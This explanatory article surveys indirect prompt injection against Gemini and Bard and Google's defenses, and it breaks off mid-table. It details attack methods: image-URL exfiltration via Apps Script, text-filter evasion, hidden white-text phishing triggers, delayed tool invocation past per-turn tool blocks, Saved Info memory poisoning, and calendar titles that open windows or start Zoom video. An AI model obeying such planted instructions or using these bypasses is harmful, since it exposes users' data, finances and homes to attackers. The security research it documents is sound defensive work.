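# Indirect prompt injection attacks on Gemini agents and Google's defenses

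## How a stranger's text can redirect Gemini

Google uses the name Gemini for both a family of large language models and the assistant it builds on them. If the user allows it, the assistant can read their email, calendar and files. It can also act for them, for example by sending a message, moving a meeting or switching on a light. Indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an AI system retrieves, such as an email, so that the system follows the attacker instead of its user. The attacker doesn't need the victim's password or access to Google's systems. Often the victim's email address is enough, because anyone can send them an email.

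### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "summarise my unread emails". A language model only produces text, so it can't open an inbox. What it can produce is a tool call, a structured request that outside software carries out. Under Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, a guide for developers, the model never runs a function itself; that job belongs to the application around it. For the email request the exchange goes roughly like this:

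1. The application sends the model a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the conversation so far and the user's four words.
2. The model returns a tool call, with the name of an email-retrieval function, its arguments and an identifier.
3. The application runs the function and gets back, say, six messages, one of which comes from the attacker.
4. The application adds all six to the prompt and sends the lot to the model again.
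5. The model returns either a summary for the user or a further tool call.

The attacker's text enters at step 4. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, calls this text the trigger. In the paper's example, a successful trigger makes the model produce a call at step 5 that forwards the user's private emails to the attacker. The application runs this call just as it ran the one in step 3, because both are well formed and come from the model.

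A user's words rarely settle which call the model should make. In Google's guide, a user asks for the lights at "a romantic level", and the model returns a call with a warm color temperature and the brightness at 25, a number the user never mentioned. Filling gaps like this is most of what makes the assistant useful, but it leaves the application with no simple record of the user's wishes to check a call against, so the application can't easily detect a call to send something that nobody asked it to send.

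### Instructions and data in one stream

Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database cannot interpret the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent separation. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a single sequence that contains both the user's request and the stranger's email.

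Developers try to separate instructions from retrieved text by putting delimiters around the text, labelling who supplied each part, or warning the model not to obey anything inside an email. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful engineering practices that do not amount to a hard security boundary. A parameterised database query keeps commands and data separate by design, but these labels reach the model through the same channel as everything else, and whether it follows them depends on its training.

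A better model does not automatically solve the problem. Shi and colleagues found that models with stronger instruction-following were in some cases easier to attack. A trigger is itself an instruction, so a model that follows instructions well may also follow the trigger. Conversely, a weak model can look secure only because it is not competent enough to carry out the attacker's request.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in current architectures, where the model maps instructions and data into the same space of numerical representations and nothing enforces a separation between them. The paper compares this to ordinary computers, which keep code and data in shared memory and need some external mechanism to tell them apart. The claim is theoretical and concerns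 only perfect prevention, so it doesn't establish how often attacks must succeed. It also applies only to systems without enforced separation, which leaves room for safeguards outside the model.

David C writes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them on their behalf. The DeepMind team also cites an academic consensus that training alone will not fully solve the problem. There is little dispute, then, that defenses will be imperfect, but it is still unclear how rare failures can become and how much damage each one does.

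### Direct injection, jailbreaks and the indirect form

Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, and people have used it loosely ever since. Shi and colleagues call a prompt injection direct when the user deliberately gives the model malicious input. A jailbreak is a direct injection that aims to get around the model's safety rules, for instance to obtain instructions for something dangerous. In an indirect injection, the user is innocent and the malicious text comes from a third party through an email, a web page or a shared file.

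In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) objects to classifying jailbreaks as prompt injection because developers who confuse the two tend to assume the worst outcome is a chatbot saying something embarrassing, and so ignore the risk to their users' data. His concern applies to Gemini, since forwarding an email is an ordinary action that no rule against hateful or dangerous content forbids. Shi and colleagues similarly note that even a perfectly safe model could follow injected instructions, because they look legitimate to the model.

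*Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), set out the indirect form of prompt injection. Earlier work had shown that users could make applications built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model, abandon their purpose or reveal their hidden instructions, but it assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues argued that when an application retrieves outside text, processing that text is comparable to running code from an unknown source, and that someone with no access to the application can steer it by placing text where it will find it. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and mock applications built on GPT-4. In Bing's browser sidebar, instructions on a web page worked even when the person reading the page couldn't see them.

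The paper also categorized the ways to deliver a trigger. An attacker can leave it on a page for a search to retrieve, email it to the victim, or trick the victim into pasting it. A short trigger can also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The paper described attacks on personal assistants that read email, access personal data and send messages, including a worm that spreads as each infected assistant emails the next. These dangers were mostly a forecast in February 2023, but Google's assistant has since gained much the same abilities as the assistants the paper described.

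### The parts of the assistant

The real assistant has several parts, which the five steps above treat as a single "model". *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) gives the best outside account of them, based on a study of Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant in early 2025. The main model, called the orchestrator, was at the time one such as Gemini 2.0 Flash or 1.5 Pro. It talks to the user, breaks a request into tasks and hands these to specialised agents. There are agents for Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Google Home, and on Android one that can open other apps on the phone. Each agent has its own tools. The Calendar agent, for example, can list, create and delete events.

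Google built some isolation into this design. Only the orchestrator may launch an agent, so the Calendar agent can't call the Google Home agent directly. Each agent's working context also stays private, and the orchestrator sees only the agent's output.

But hostile text can travel in an agent's output. If a user asks about the week's meetings, the Calendar agent has to report their titles, and one of those titles may be a trigger. The trigger then enters the context of the orchestrator, the only component allowed to launch everything else. Nassi and colleagues used this route to control lights, a boiler and windows from a calendar invitation. Isolation stops agents from calling each other in a chain, but it does little to protect the orchestrator, which must read what the agents return in order to do its job.

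Memory determines how long an injection lasts. Session memory holds the current conversation, so a trigger that enters with the first answer is still there several replies later. Saved Info holds facts and preferences that carry over into new conversations. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, a help page that now lists these entries under "Personal context", gives examples such as always suggesting vegetarian recipes. The user can add entries in the settings or by asking Gemini to remember something during a chat, which means that a conversation can write to long-term memory. If a trigger gets the assistant to save an entry, that entry keeps affecting later sessions, without another email from the attacker, until the user finds and deletes it.

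Gemini can use more data and tools than it could when Nassi and colleagues examined it. In early 2026 Google described Personal Intelligence, a feature then open to adult subscribers in the US, which lets Gemini combine material from Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube history and saved Search data. Gemini can now also browse websites, run code and work across a user's files, according to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*. In the same document, Google says that classifiers scan outside content for injections before it reaches the planner, the model that decides what to do next, and that no detector catches every attempt. Some hostile text will therefore still reach the planner.

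### What a theft needs, and what a device attack needs

A trigger in the model's context does no harm by itself. Willison lists three conditions for exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place the attacker can read. The assistant must have access to private data, take in content that an attacker can control, and have some way to communicate with the outside. He calls these conditions the lethal trifecta. An assistant that can read an inbox and send mail meets all three with its email tools alone.

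Stolen data often leaves by a less obvious route than a sent email. If the assistant loads an image or shows the user a link, the web address can carry stolen text to the attacker's server. Shi and colleagues tested a version in which the attacker shares a calendar event with the victim, and the model writes the private data into the event's description. Willison reports that when researchers found such thefts in commercial products, the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route the data took. That makes sense, because ordinary software can enforce a rule about where data may go without having to recognise the attack.

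An attacker can turn on somebody's boiler without a way to send data out. The attack needs hostile text in context, a tool that controls the device, and an application that runs the tool call without first asking the user. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adjusts Willison's list to cover this case. Its three properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to "sensitive systems or private data", and being able to "change state or communicate externally". An agent may have any two of them within a session. If it needs all three, a human or some other reliable check should approve its actions.

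A home assistant that reads invitations and controls the windows has all three properties if the windows count as a sensitive system, as they surely should. Someone who considers only private data could conclude that it has just two.

Meta's example is an imaginary email assistant, which becomes less useful if any one property is removed. It would have to ignore mail from strangers, lose access to the real inbox, or ask the user to approve each draft to a new recipient. The last option seems to limit the assistant least, though Meta concedes that users may confirm a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't cover lesser harms, such as a false summary of an email, which requires only the hostile text and a user who trusts the answer.

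### Counting successes

Most claims about how well Gemini resists these attacks use an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack achieves its stated goal. That goal needs a strict definition. Shi and colleagues, for example, count a theft only if the model correctly calls the right function with the private information inside the call, not if it just prints the text of such a call.

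An attack success rate (ASR) for a defended system means little unless the reader knows whether the attack was static or adaptive. In a static attack, the attacker reuses, unchanged, text written without the tested defense in mind. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises the text against that defense. To illustrate why this matters, a hypothetical test could use 200 conversations, each containing a different made-up passport number, and a trigger designed to get the number emailed to the attacker.

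| Invented test | Successful thefts out of 200 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 160 | 80% |
| New defense, same trigger (static) | 20 | 10% |
| New defense, trigger reworked against it (adaptive) | 120 | 60% |

On the static test, the defense appears to stop seven out of eight attacks that used to work. It stops one in four when the attacker keeps rewording the trigger until something gets through. Only the second figure is a useful measure of protection against an attacker who knows about the defense and has a few hours to work around it. Shi and colleagues write that without adaptive tests they would have overestimated the robustness of Gemini 2.5. Adaptive attacks don't always succeed more often than static ones, because a defense can disrupt the search for a better trigger while remaining vulnerable to an old one. Careful testers therefore run both static and adaptive attacks.

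A low adaptive ASR can overstate or understate a user's risk. The DeepMind tests assume that the assistant has already retrieved the hostile message, which won't happen every time in real life, so the figure overstates the risk from a single email. But repeated attempts raise the risk. If one email succeeds 10% of the time and each attempt were independent, ten emails would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists a trigger once will probably resist a near copy. Still, sending another email takes almost no effort, and Willison remarks that in web security a product that catches 95% of attacks has failed.

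## Attacks through shared documents and emails, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023 Google added a feature called Extensions to Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. Extensions let Bard read users' Gmail, Docs and Drive and search Maps, YouTube, and Google's flight and hotel listings. Within weeks, two groups of security researchers had separately found the same way to extract private text from Bard.

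### How an image carried text out of Bard

Johann Rehberger, who publishes his security research on the blog Embrace The Red, tested Bard with Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake, first author of the 2023 paper on indirect prompt injection. In his post *Hacking Google Bard*, he says he first asked Bard to summarise some of his older YouTube videos and found that it followed instructions he had planted in them. Bard also followed instructions planted in a Google Doc. Documents are more worrying than videos because an attacker can share one with someone without their consent.

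To steal data, Rehberger also needed a way to send it out of Bard, and he found one in how Bard displayed images. Bard wrote its answers in markdown, a notation for formatting plain text, and the web page converted them for display. In markdown, an image is a web address with some punctuation around it. When an answer contains one, the browser contacts the server at that address to fetch the image, without a click from the user. The server receives the whole address, including any text on the end of it, such as "my+flight+leaves+Tuesday". So if a trigger gets the model to write part of the conversation into the address, the browser sends those words to whoever runs the server, even if the server never returns an image.

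Marketers have long used the same mechanism to track email. Second Thoughts' *Anatomy of a Hack*, which explains the Bard attack for general readers, points out that a sender can put a different image address in each message and tell from the image requests which recipients have opened their email. This is one reason Gmail sometimes hides images until the user asks for them.

Bard's web page had a partial defense, a content security policy that listed the sites from which the browser could load images and other material. Almost every site on the list belonged to Google, so the browser refused to fetch an image from Rehberger's own server. But Apps Script, Google's tool for automating documents, lets members of the public run scripts at Google addresses. Rehberger wrote a script that copied any text added to its address into a Google Doc he controlled, and set it so that anyone could call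 it without logging in. Because the script had a Google address, the browser allowed Bard's page to request an image from it.

In Rehberger's demonstration, the victim chatted with Bard and then brought the attacker's document into the conversation. The document was written as a legal department's notice to everyone who read it. It contained instructions for Bard to put the first 20 words of the conversation into an image address, along with several worked examples. Rehberger hadn't needed examples with other chatbots, but Bard didn't put the text in the right place without them, and he took ten tries to get the wording right. Bard then wrote the image address, the browser requested it without the victim clicking anything, and the victim's words appeared in the attacker's document.

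Roni Carta and Justin Gardner obtained email text through Bard during a bug-hunting event that Google ran for its AI products. They started on Extensions the morning it came out. *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000* (Carta, 2024) describes how they had Bard copy the text of the latest message in an inbox into an image address. They hosted their server on Google Cloud, whose customers also get addresses on a domain that Bard's list allowed. Bard then began refusing every request that mentioned the domain, so Google apparently had a text filter as well. They got past it by disguising part of the domain's spelling and routing the request through a redirect on Google's main site.

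The instructions Carta published look typed directly into the chat rather than planted in an email from a stranger. His account is therefore good evidence of what data could leave Bard, but Rehberger's document is better evidence that an outsider could trigger the leak.

Google treated this as a security flaw and paid Carta and Gardner $20,000, plus a bonus of $1,337. Rehberger reported his version on September 19, 2023. When he asked about it on October 19, Google confirmed that it had fixed the problem but did not tell him how. The list of permitted sites had not changed and Bard still displayed images, so he guessed that Google was now filtering out addresses containing user data.

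If he was right, Google left the weak list in place and added a second check before it. A list of trusted sites fails if any of them accepts data from the public, and Google's domains include many services that do. In January 2026, Willison described the same mistake in the email product Superhuman, which allowed images from the Google Docs domain. Google Forms is also on that domain and stores data sent to it in a URL.

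Google's fix for Bard did not cover its other products. In 2024 Rehberger found that NotebookLM, which answers questions about files the user uploads, could leak data when one of those files contained a trigger, as he reported in Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*. He also got data out through images in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. According to Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio*, the site had no content security policy to restrict images, and Google fixed the problem quickly.

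Gemini now strips suspicious images and links from its answers. The security company WithSecure later tried to extract data from Gemini automatically or with a single click from the user. According to WithSecure's *When your AI Assistant has an evil twin*, Gemini's defenses stopped every attempt, so the testers had to deceive the user instead.

### False security warnings in Gmail summaries

In 2024, HiddenLayer, an AI security company, showed that deceiving users can work well when the false information comes from Google's own assistant. Its demonstration used Gemini for Workspace, the version of the assistant that appears in a sidebar next to Gmail, Slides and Drive.

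Martin and Yeung (2024), in *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*, describe an email containing instructions in white text on a white background. When the victim asks Gemini in the sidebar about their itinerary for a trip to Cancun, it replies that their password has been compromised and that they must change it immediately at a web address resembling Google's. The hidden instructions also tell Gemini not to reveal the email's contents. Martin and Yeung strengthened the instructions with the kind of markers that separate messages in a model's prompt, though they say these aren't essential.

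An attacker can improve the odds that Gemini retrieves the hostile text by choosing the document's title. HiddenLayer had attacked Gemini through its Workspace extension earlier in 2024. Its spokesperson said in SC Media's *Google Gemini bugs enable prompt leaks injection via Workspace plugin* that someone who knows the victim is planning a trip can name a document "Travel itinerary". Martin and Yeung shared a Drive document from one account to another, gave it a title that mentioned bananas, and asked Gemini in the second account to summarize the banana document. Gemini followed the instructions inside it.

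In Slides, the victim only had to open the presentation, without asking Gemini anything. Gemini summarised it automatically, which set off a trigger in the speaker notes. The researchers used this to replace the summary with a poem based on the lyrics of a 1980s pop song.

They reported the Gmail and Slides attacks to Google. Google closed the Gmail report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and said it already knew about the Slides problem, which it also considered intended behavior.

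Ten months later, 0din, a Mozilla program that pays people who find flaws in AI systems, published another report on the Gmail attack, from a researcher it did not name. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes the steps. The attacker sends an email that ends with an instruction in white text or a font size of zero. The victim opens the message, sees nothing odd and clicks "Summarize this email". Gemini receives the message's underlying code, including the hidden text. It follows the instruction and adds a warning to its summary that the victim's Gmail password has been compromised, along with a phone number that reaches the attacker.

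The email in this version contains no link or attachment, and Figueroa writes that spam filters detect only harmless prose. A tag labelled the hidden instruction as coming from an administrator. Figueroa says that Gemini gives such text higher priority, but this is an outsider's inference from the attack's success, and a plainer instruction may have worked just as well. A journalist repeated the test for Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* and got Gemini to include links to live phishing sites in its warnings.

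This time, Google said that it had updated its models to recognize such instructions and block phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). It also told the press that it had seen no sign of anyone manipulating Gemini in this way, SC Media reported. A month earlier, Google (2025) had described its defenses, one of which surrounds retrieved content with reminders to ignore hostile instructions, but Figueroa maintained that the attack still worked.

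Google's rules for bug reports may partly explain why it called the false warning intended behavior in 2024. Under the criteria that Google (2023) published for its AI products, a prompt injection counts if the victim can't see it and it changes the victim's account or assets. Misleading output that people produce in their own session does not count. The false warning fits neither description. The victim can't see the instruction, but nothing in the account changes until the victim acts on the warning. The exclusion is meant for people who jailbreak a chatbot themselves, whereas here a stranger writes the misleading text and the account holder reads it.

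Researchers outside Google disagree about how serious this is. 0din rated the risk as moderate, because an attacker can send the email in bulk but still needs the victim to act. Nassi and colleagues assessed a similar attack, in which Gemini shows the user a malicious link. They rated its impact on privacy as critical and its likelihood as "likely", which makes the overall risk "very high" on their scale. They argue that people trust Google's assistant more than they trust an email or a text message.

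Their likelihood score averages six factors, each marked from 0 to 3: the equipment, expertise, opportunity, inside knowledge and preparation time that an attack requires, and how much the victim must do. Most of their attacks average 2.5. Phishing gets a zero for the victim's part because victims must hand over the details themselves, but this only lowers its average to about 2.2. The score therefore mostly measures how easy an attack is to launch and is a poor guide to how many people would fall for it, which neither 0din nor HiddenLayer measured either. A proper estimate of the danger would require testing how ordinary users respond to the false warnings.

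Figueroa suggests removing invisible text before it reaches the model and flagging summaries that contain phone numbers or urgent security language. Removing invisible text would stop white text in an email, but an attacker doesn't always have to hide the instruction. WithSecure left its trigger visible, reasoning that someone who lets Gemini manage their inbox may not read the emails. Flagging urgent language would catch more attacks, but it would also flag real warnings from the user's bank.

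### Waiting for the user's next message

A false warning changes only what Gemini tells the user. To make Gemini act on hostile text, an attacker has to trigger a tool call, and Google had a rule against that. Rehberger encountered the rule in November 2023, when Gemini was still called Bard. He recounts in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* that he gave the assistant an image containing instructions to call a series of extensions. The flight, hotel and YouTube extensions ran, but the Workspace Extension, which opens the user's emails and documents, did not.

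He concluded that Google blocks the more sensitive tools whenever outside content enters the conversation, but only for the current turn, meaning one message from the user and the assistant's reply to it. His way around the rule was delayed tool invocation: planting an instruction that takes effect only after the user's next ordinary reply, so that the action appears to follow from the user's words. It works like this:

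1. The attacker emails the victim. The email contains an instruction for the model to carry out when the user makes another request.
2. The victim asks Gemini about the email. Gemini retrieves it, and for this turn the sensitive tools are off limits. The reply repeats the planted instruction, which is now part of the conversation.
3. The victim asks for something else. Gemini hasn't retrieved any outside content in this new turn, so the block no longer applies.
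4. The model receives the whole conversation again, planted instruction included, and calls the sensitive tool.

In Rehberger's test, the tool searched his Drive for a document about cats and printed its text in the chat, though he had never asked for it.

Google's rule used the timing of a tool call to infer who had requested it. If a call comes in the same turn as a stranger's email, the email may well have caused it, and if it comes right after a user's message, the user probably wanted it. This inference is reasonable in normal conversations, but the attacker's trigger stays in session memory, so the attacker can choose the turn in which the call occurs.

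Rehberger told Google about this in November 2023, and Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue but did not say what it would do. He agreed that the damage was limited at the time. An attacker who copied a private document into the victim's chat window still needed a way to get it out, and Google had just blocked the method that used images. He warned that the impact would be high if someone found another way to extract data, or if Google added extensions that could write as well as read. Google later added tools that could write, and Nassi and colleagues then used the same delay to operate devices in a home.

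### A false memory in Saved Info

One of the new tools wrote to Saved Info, Gemini's long-term memory. At the time, only paying Gemini Advanced subscribers had this feature. Rehberger tested it and published the result on Embrace The Red in February 2025 as *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*.

The memory tool appeared to follow the same rule as the Workspace Extension, so a document could not make Gemini write to memory in the turn in which Gemini read it. Rehberger prepared a document about Albert Einstein with a trigger at the top. When the user uploads it and asks for a summary, Gemini summarizes it normally, then states what to save if the user answers "yes", "sure" or "no", and finally offers to tell the user more about Einstein. Whether the user accepts or declines, the reply contains one of the trigger words, and Gemini calls the memory tool.

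Rehberger's Saved Info page then recorded that he was 102 years old, liked ice cream and cookies, and thought the earth was flat. He asked Gemini for his age to confirm that the entry worked.

Google stores Saved Info outside the conversation, so the false entry outlasts the chat that produced it, and deleting the Einstein document doesn't remove it. The entry appears on the same page as things the user did ask Gemini to remember. Such entries can also be harmful. Nassi and colleagues give the example of one that tells Gemini always to recommend a particular investment.

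An attentive user had two chances to notice the attack. The planted sentence was visible in the summary, just above the closing question, and Gemini displays a notice with a link to the Saved Info page whenever it stores something. Rehberger describes the attack as partly social engineering because it depends on the user continuing the conversation, which he thinks most people would do. The method is not specific to Gemini, though it may have worked unusually well there. Rehberger had also tried the delay against the memory of OpenAI's ChatGPT, where, according to Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, it worked a few times but was unreliable.

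Rehberger reported the memory attack in December 2024, more than a year after telling Google about the underlying technique. Google classed it as an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact, but said the product team might still fix it. The rating matters to researchers because Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* tie the size of a reward to an attack's impact and probability. Rehberger replied that the impact on an individual can be significant even if such attacks are rare. He also expected them to become more likely as models handle longer texts, since a planted sentence is harder to spot in a long answer.

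Nassi and colleagues take a position between the two. They did not repeat the experiment, but they rated the impact of false memories as minor, close to Google's view, and the likelihood as very high, the opposite of Google's view. Much of that gap comes from their scoring, which emphasizes how little an attacker needs. Google's low impact rating is defensible based on the demonstration alone, since the only result was a silly biography that its owner could delete. The rating is less convincing for an entry that steers someone's financial decisions for months, which the same method would also have planted.

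Google has since changed what it asks researchers to look for. SecurityWeek reported that the AI bug bounty Google announced in October 2025 covers attacks leading to "persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment". A planted memory seems to be a clear example.

Rehberger proposed that Gemini ask the user before it saves any memory. He also recommended requiring the user's approval for every sensitive tool call once untrusted content has entered a conversation. This would counter delayed attacks, because the restriction would last as long as the hostile text remained in the conversation. It would also be a nuisance, because an assistant that reads email takes in untrusted content in nearly every conversation and would be asking for permission most of the time.

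## The calendar invitations that controlled a smart home

Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University, Stav Cohen of the Technion and Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach studied how much a stranger could do with Gemini's newer tools, often by sending only a calendar invitation.

Nassi and colleagues also wanted to persuade security professionals, many of whom regard attacks on AI systems as exotic. They blame this view on a decade of academic attacks on image classifiers, which typically required access to the model's internals, a cluster of expensive processors and specialist training. The attacker in their study needs a laptop and the victim's email address. They hoped the paper would change opinion about AI assistants the way the 2015 remote hack of a Jeep Cherokee changed opinion about connected cars.

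In the paper's threat model, the attacker is often someone the victim knows. A spouse or boss wants to find out where the victim is, a burglar wants a window open, and an obsessive fan wants video of a celebrity. An acquaintance has an advantage over a stranger because Google Calendar can be set to accept invitations only from people the user already knows.

### From an invitation to an open window

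The attacker writes the trigger into the title of a calendar event. The title begins with text that imitates the end of the calendar data, so that what follows looks like a new instruction. It then claims that the user wants Gemini to operate Google Home, names the action, and tells Gemini to wait until the user says something like "thanks" or "great". The attack runs like this:

1. The attacker sends the invitation, and Google Calendar adds the event to the victim's calendar.
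2. The victim asks Gemini, "what are my next events?"
3. The orchestrator launches the Calendar agent, which fetches the events and reports their titles, including the trigger.
4. The agent's report enters the orchestrator's context. Gemini answers the question, and the window stays shut.
5. The victim says "thanks". The orchestrator receives the whole conversation again, follows the planted instruction and launches the Google Home agent, which opens the window.

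To target the boiler or the lights, the attacker only had to change the action in the invitation's title. All three attacks used the Gemini mobile app and home devices that the assistant could already control.

The wait in step 4 is the delayed tool invocation that Embrace The Red had described a year earlier. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a report on later attacks, explains that the researchers needed it because Google's safeguards stopped an injected instruction from activating an unrelated agent straight away. Waiting hinders the attacker very little. Tom's Hardware's *Google's AI could be tricked into enabling spam* makes fun of the victim's habit of thanking a machine, but the invitation's title can list several ordinary replies as triggers. In an attack that deleted calendar events, the researchers let any English word of more than two letters set off the deletion.

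The victim has to ask Gemini about their calendar but doesn't have to open a strange file or follow a link. Nassi and colleagues therefore call this a "1/2-click" attack, between one that requires a click and one that requires no action. The reasoning is sound, since people check their meetings several times a day and have no reason to think that doing so is dangerous.

### Why isolating the agents did not help

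The window attack broke neither of Google's isolation rules. The orchestrator launched the Google Home agent, as it does whenever a user asks to open a window. The Calendar agent didn't launch anything, and the Google Home agent never read the calendar.

Those rules did not cover the reason for a launch. By step 5, the orchestrator's context contained the user's question, a list of meetings, a planted instruction and the word "thanks". Google had no rule that kept the planted instruction from influencing how the orchestrator responded to "thanks".

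Google could have kept the trigger away from the orchestrator by having the Calendar agent return only times and attendees. But users who ask about their meetings want to know what the meetings are, and the attacker had put the trigger in the field that contains this information, so the assistant could hardly leave that field out.

The attacker also gained more power than the Calendar agent, the part of the assistant that first read the trigger. That agent's own tools are for viewing and changing the calendar, but the orchestrator let the attacker use a calendar title to reach everything else the user had connected. Nassi and colleagues call this lateral movement, the security term for breaking into one machine on a network and moving from there to others.

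### From the calendar to the phone

The researchers sort their attacks into five classes, according to how far the trigger's effects reach:

- **Short-term context poisoning** changes what Gemini tells the user during one conversation.
- **Long-term memory poisoning** changes Saved Info, and so affects later conversations too.
- **Tool misuse** turns an agent's own tools against the user, as when a calendar title makes Gemini delete a calendar event.
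- **Automatic agent invocation** uses one agent to bring in the trigger and another to act on it. The window attack belongs here.
- **Automatic app invocation** goes outside Gemini and opens other apps on the phone.

The last class works only on Android, where Gemini has a Utilities agent that can open apps and web addresses. An attacker who can make a phone open an address can carry out several attacks.

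The simplest attack finds the victim's approximate location. When the victim thanks Gemini, the phone's browser opens a page on the attacker's server, which records the phone's IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection. The attacker can use that address to geolocate the victim, but services that match IP addresses to places often get the right city and rarely the right street. The same visit also started downloading a file to the phone, though the researchers don't claim that the file opened or installed itself.

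In the Zoom attack, the address is a link to a meeting the attacker is hosting. The phone opens the Zoom app, which joins the meeting and starts sending video of the victim. Gemini doesn't need to operate the camera, because the victim has already given Zoom permission to use it. The researchers carried out this attack with a calendar invitation and also with an email whose subject line held the trigger.

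The data theft used two invitations. The first contained instructions for Gemini to begin its answer about the day's events with a "source" web address and to add the event titles to the end of that address. The second contained instructions to open the address when the user said "thanks". The browser then sent the titles of six meetings to a website that logs every request it receives.

The 2023 attacks on Bard used the same trick of sending data out through a web address. Google had blocked that route, but the Utilities agent later created another through the phone's browser, which, unlike Bard, had no list of permitted sites to get around.

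The email attack needed only one message, whose subject line told Gemini to list recent subjects, add one of them to a web address and open the address after the user's next "thanks". The researchers' summary refers to exfiltrating "a user's emails", but only one email's subject left the phone in the demonstration. A subject line can be sensitive, but it reveals much less than the contents of an inbox, and the paper doesn't show how much text this method could carry.

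### What the researchers showed and what they inferred

The paper's abstract announces 14 demonstrated attack scenarios. By its own account of each one, the researchers demonstrated 11.

| Outcome | Class | Basis in the paper | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive speech | Short-term context | Demonstration | High |
| Spam | Short-term context | Demonstration | Medium |
| Phishing | Short-term context | Inference from the spam attack | Very high |
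| Disinformation through a false memory | Long-term memory | Rehberger's earlier result | Low |
| Deleting or adding events | Tool misuse | Demonstration | Medium |
| Opening a window | Agent invocation | Demonstration | Critical |
| Switching on a boiler | Agent invocation | Demonstration | High |
| Switching lights | Agent invocation | Demonstration | High |
| Starting a file download | App invocation | Demonstration | Medium |
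| Locating the user | App invocation | Demonstration | High |
| Streaming video through Zoom | App invocation | Demonstration | Critical |
| Stealing meeting titles | App invocation | Demonstration | Very high |
| Stealing email subjects | App invocation | Demonstration | Critical |
| Worm | App invocation | Description only | Critical |

Phishing requires the least extrapolation of the three. In the spam attack, Gemini responded to the user's thanks by recommending a Kickstarter project and linking to its page. An attacker who can choose that link could instead choose one to a fake login page.

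For the memory attack, Nassi and colleagues rely on Rehberger's experiment with Saved Info. SafeBreach reported in 2026 that the original team's delayed trigger had failed to write to Gemini's long-term memory or schedule recurring actions, although it worked for the other tools. The SafeBreach author suspected that Google applied a stricter check to long-term features. Rehberger's attack worked on the version of Gemini he tested in late 2024, but Nassi and colleagues' paper is not evidence that it still worked a few months later.

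The worm is the most speculative item on the list. It would steal the addresses of the victim's contacts and data from their emails, send both to the attacker's server, and then email the same trigger to each contact. The researchers had shown that the first victim's phone could send out an email subject, but not that it could send out a contact list or that a second victim's assistant would pass the infection on. They still rated the worm's risk as critical, the same rating they gave the window and Zoom attacks that they had recorded on video.

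Nassi and colleagues also predict two other threats. The first is "digital mines", triggers that an attacker leaves in public for anyone's assistant to find. For instance, an attacker could put a trigger in the name of a fake restaurant on Google Maps and affect anyone who asked Gemini for somewhere to eat nearby. The second threat concerns assistants that process messages as they arrive, without a request from the user, as Apple's does when it summarises notifications.

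### Where the 73% comes from

Most coverage of the study repeated its finding that 73% of the threats pose a "High-Critical" risk to users. The researchers arrived at this figure by adapting ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cybersecurity in cars. They scored each threat's likelihood and impact, then looked up the combination in a table.

The 73% figure doesn't quite match the paper's own list. The text classifies four threats as critical, two as very high and four as high, which makes 10 out of 14, or 71%. The figure probably comes from counting the Zoom attack twice, which gives 11 out of 15. The paper's risk table has separate columns for that attack's invitation and email versions, and Nassi and colleagues counted 15 exploitations when they described the work for a conference talk.

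A difference of two percentage points is unimportant, and the result doesn't depend on the undemonstrated attacks. Without those three, which are phishing, the false memory and the worm, 8 of the remaining 11 threats rate high or above, again 73%.

A bigger problem is that the percentage describes the researchers' list of threats, not how many attacks on Gemini succeed or how many users are in danger. Every threat except phishing gets the same likelihood score, so the ranking depends almost entirely on impact. At that likelihood, a threat is rated high or worse whenever its impact is at least moderate. The headline figure therefore means that about three-quarters of the outcomes the researchers chose to list would do at least moderate harm. If they had counted the boiler and the lights as one threat, the share would have been 9 out of 13, or 69%.

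The impact scores cover safety, privacy, money and disruption to the user's activities, and the worst of these usually decides the result. This produces some odd ratings. Opening a window is rated critical because of privacy, since someone could photograph the resident through it, while the risk that a burglar climbs in is rated severe, one step lower. The false memory's impact is minor in the text but negligible in the table, and only "negligible" fits its low overall risk. Many of these scores could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

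### How the likelihood score falls

The likelihood score is the average of the six factors described earlier, and a higher score means an easier attack. Nassi and colleagues calculated it for Gemini as they found it and again for Gemini with safeguards they propose.

| Factor | As tested | With the proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of processors) |
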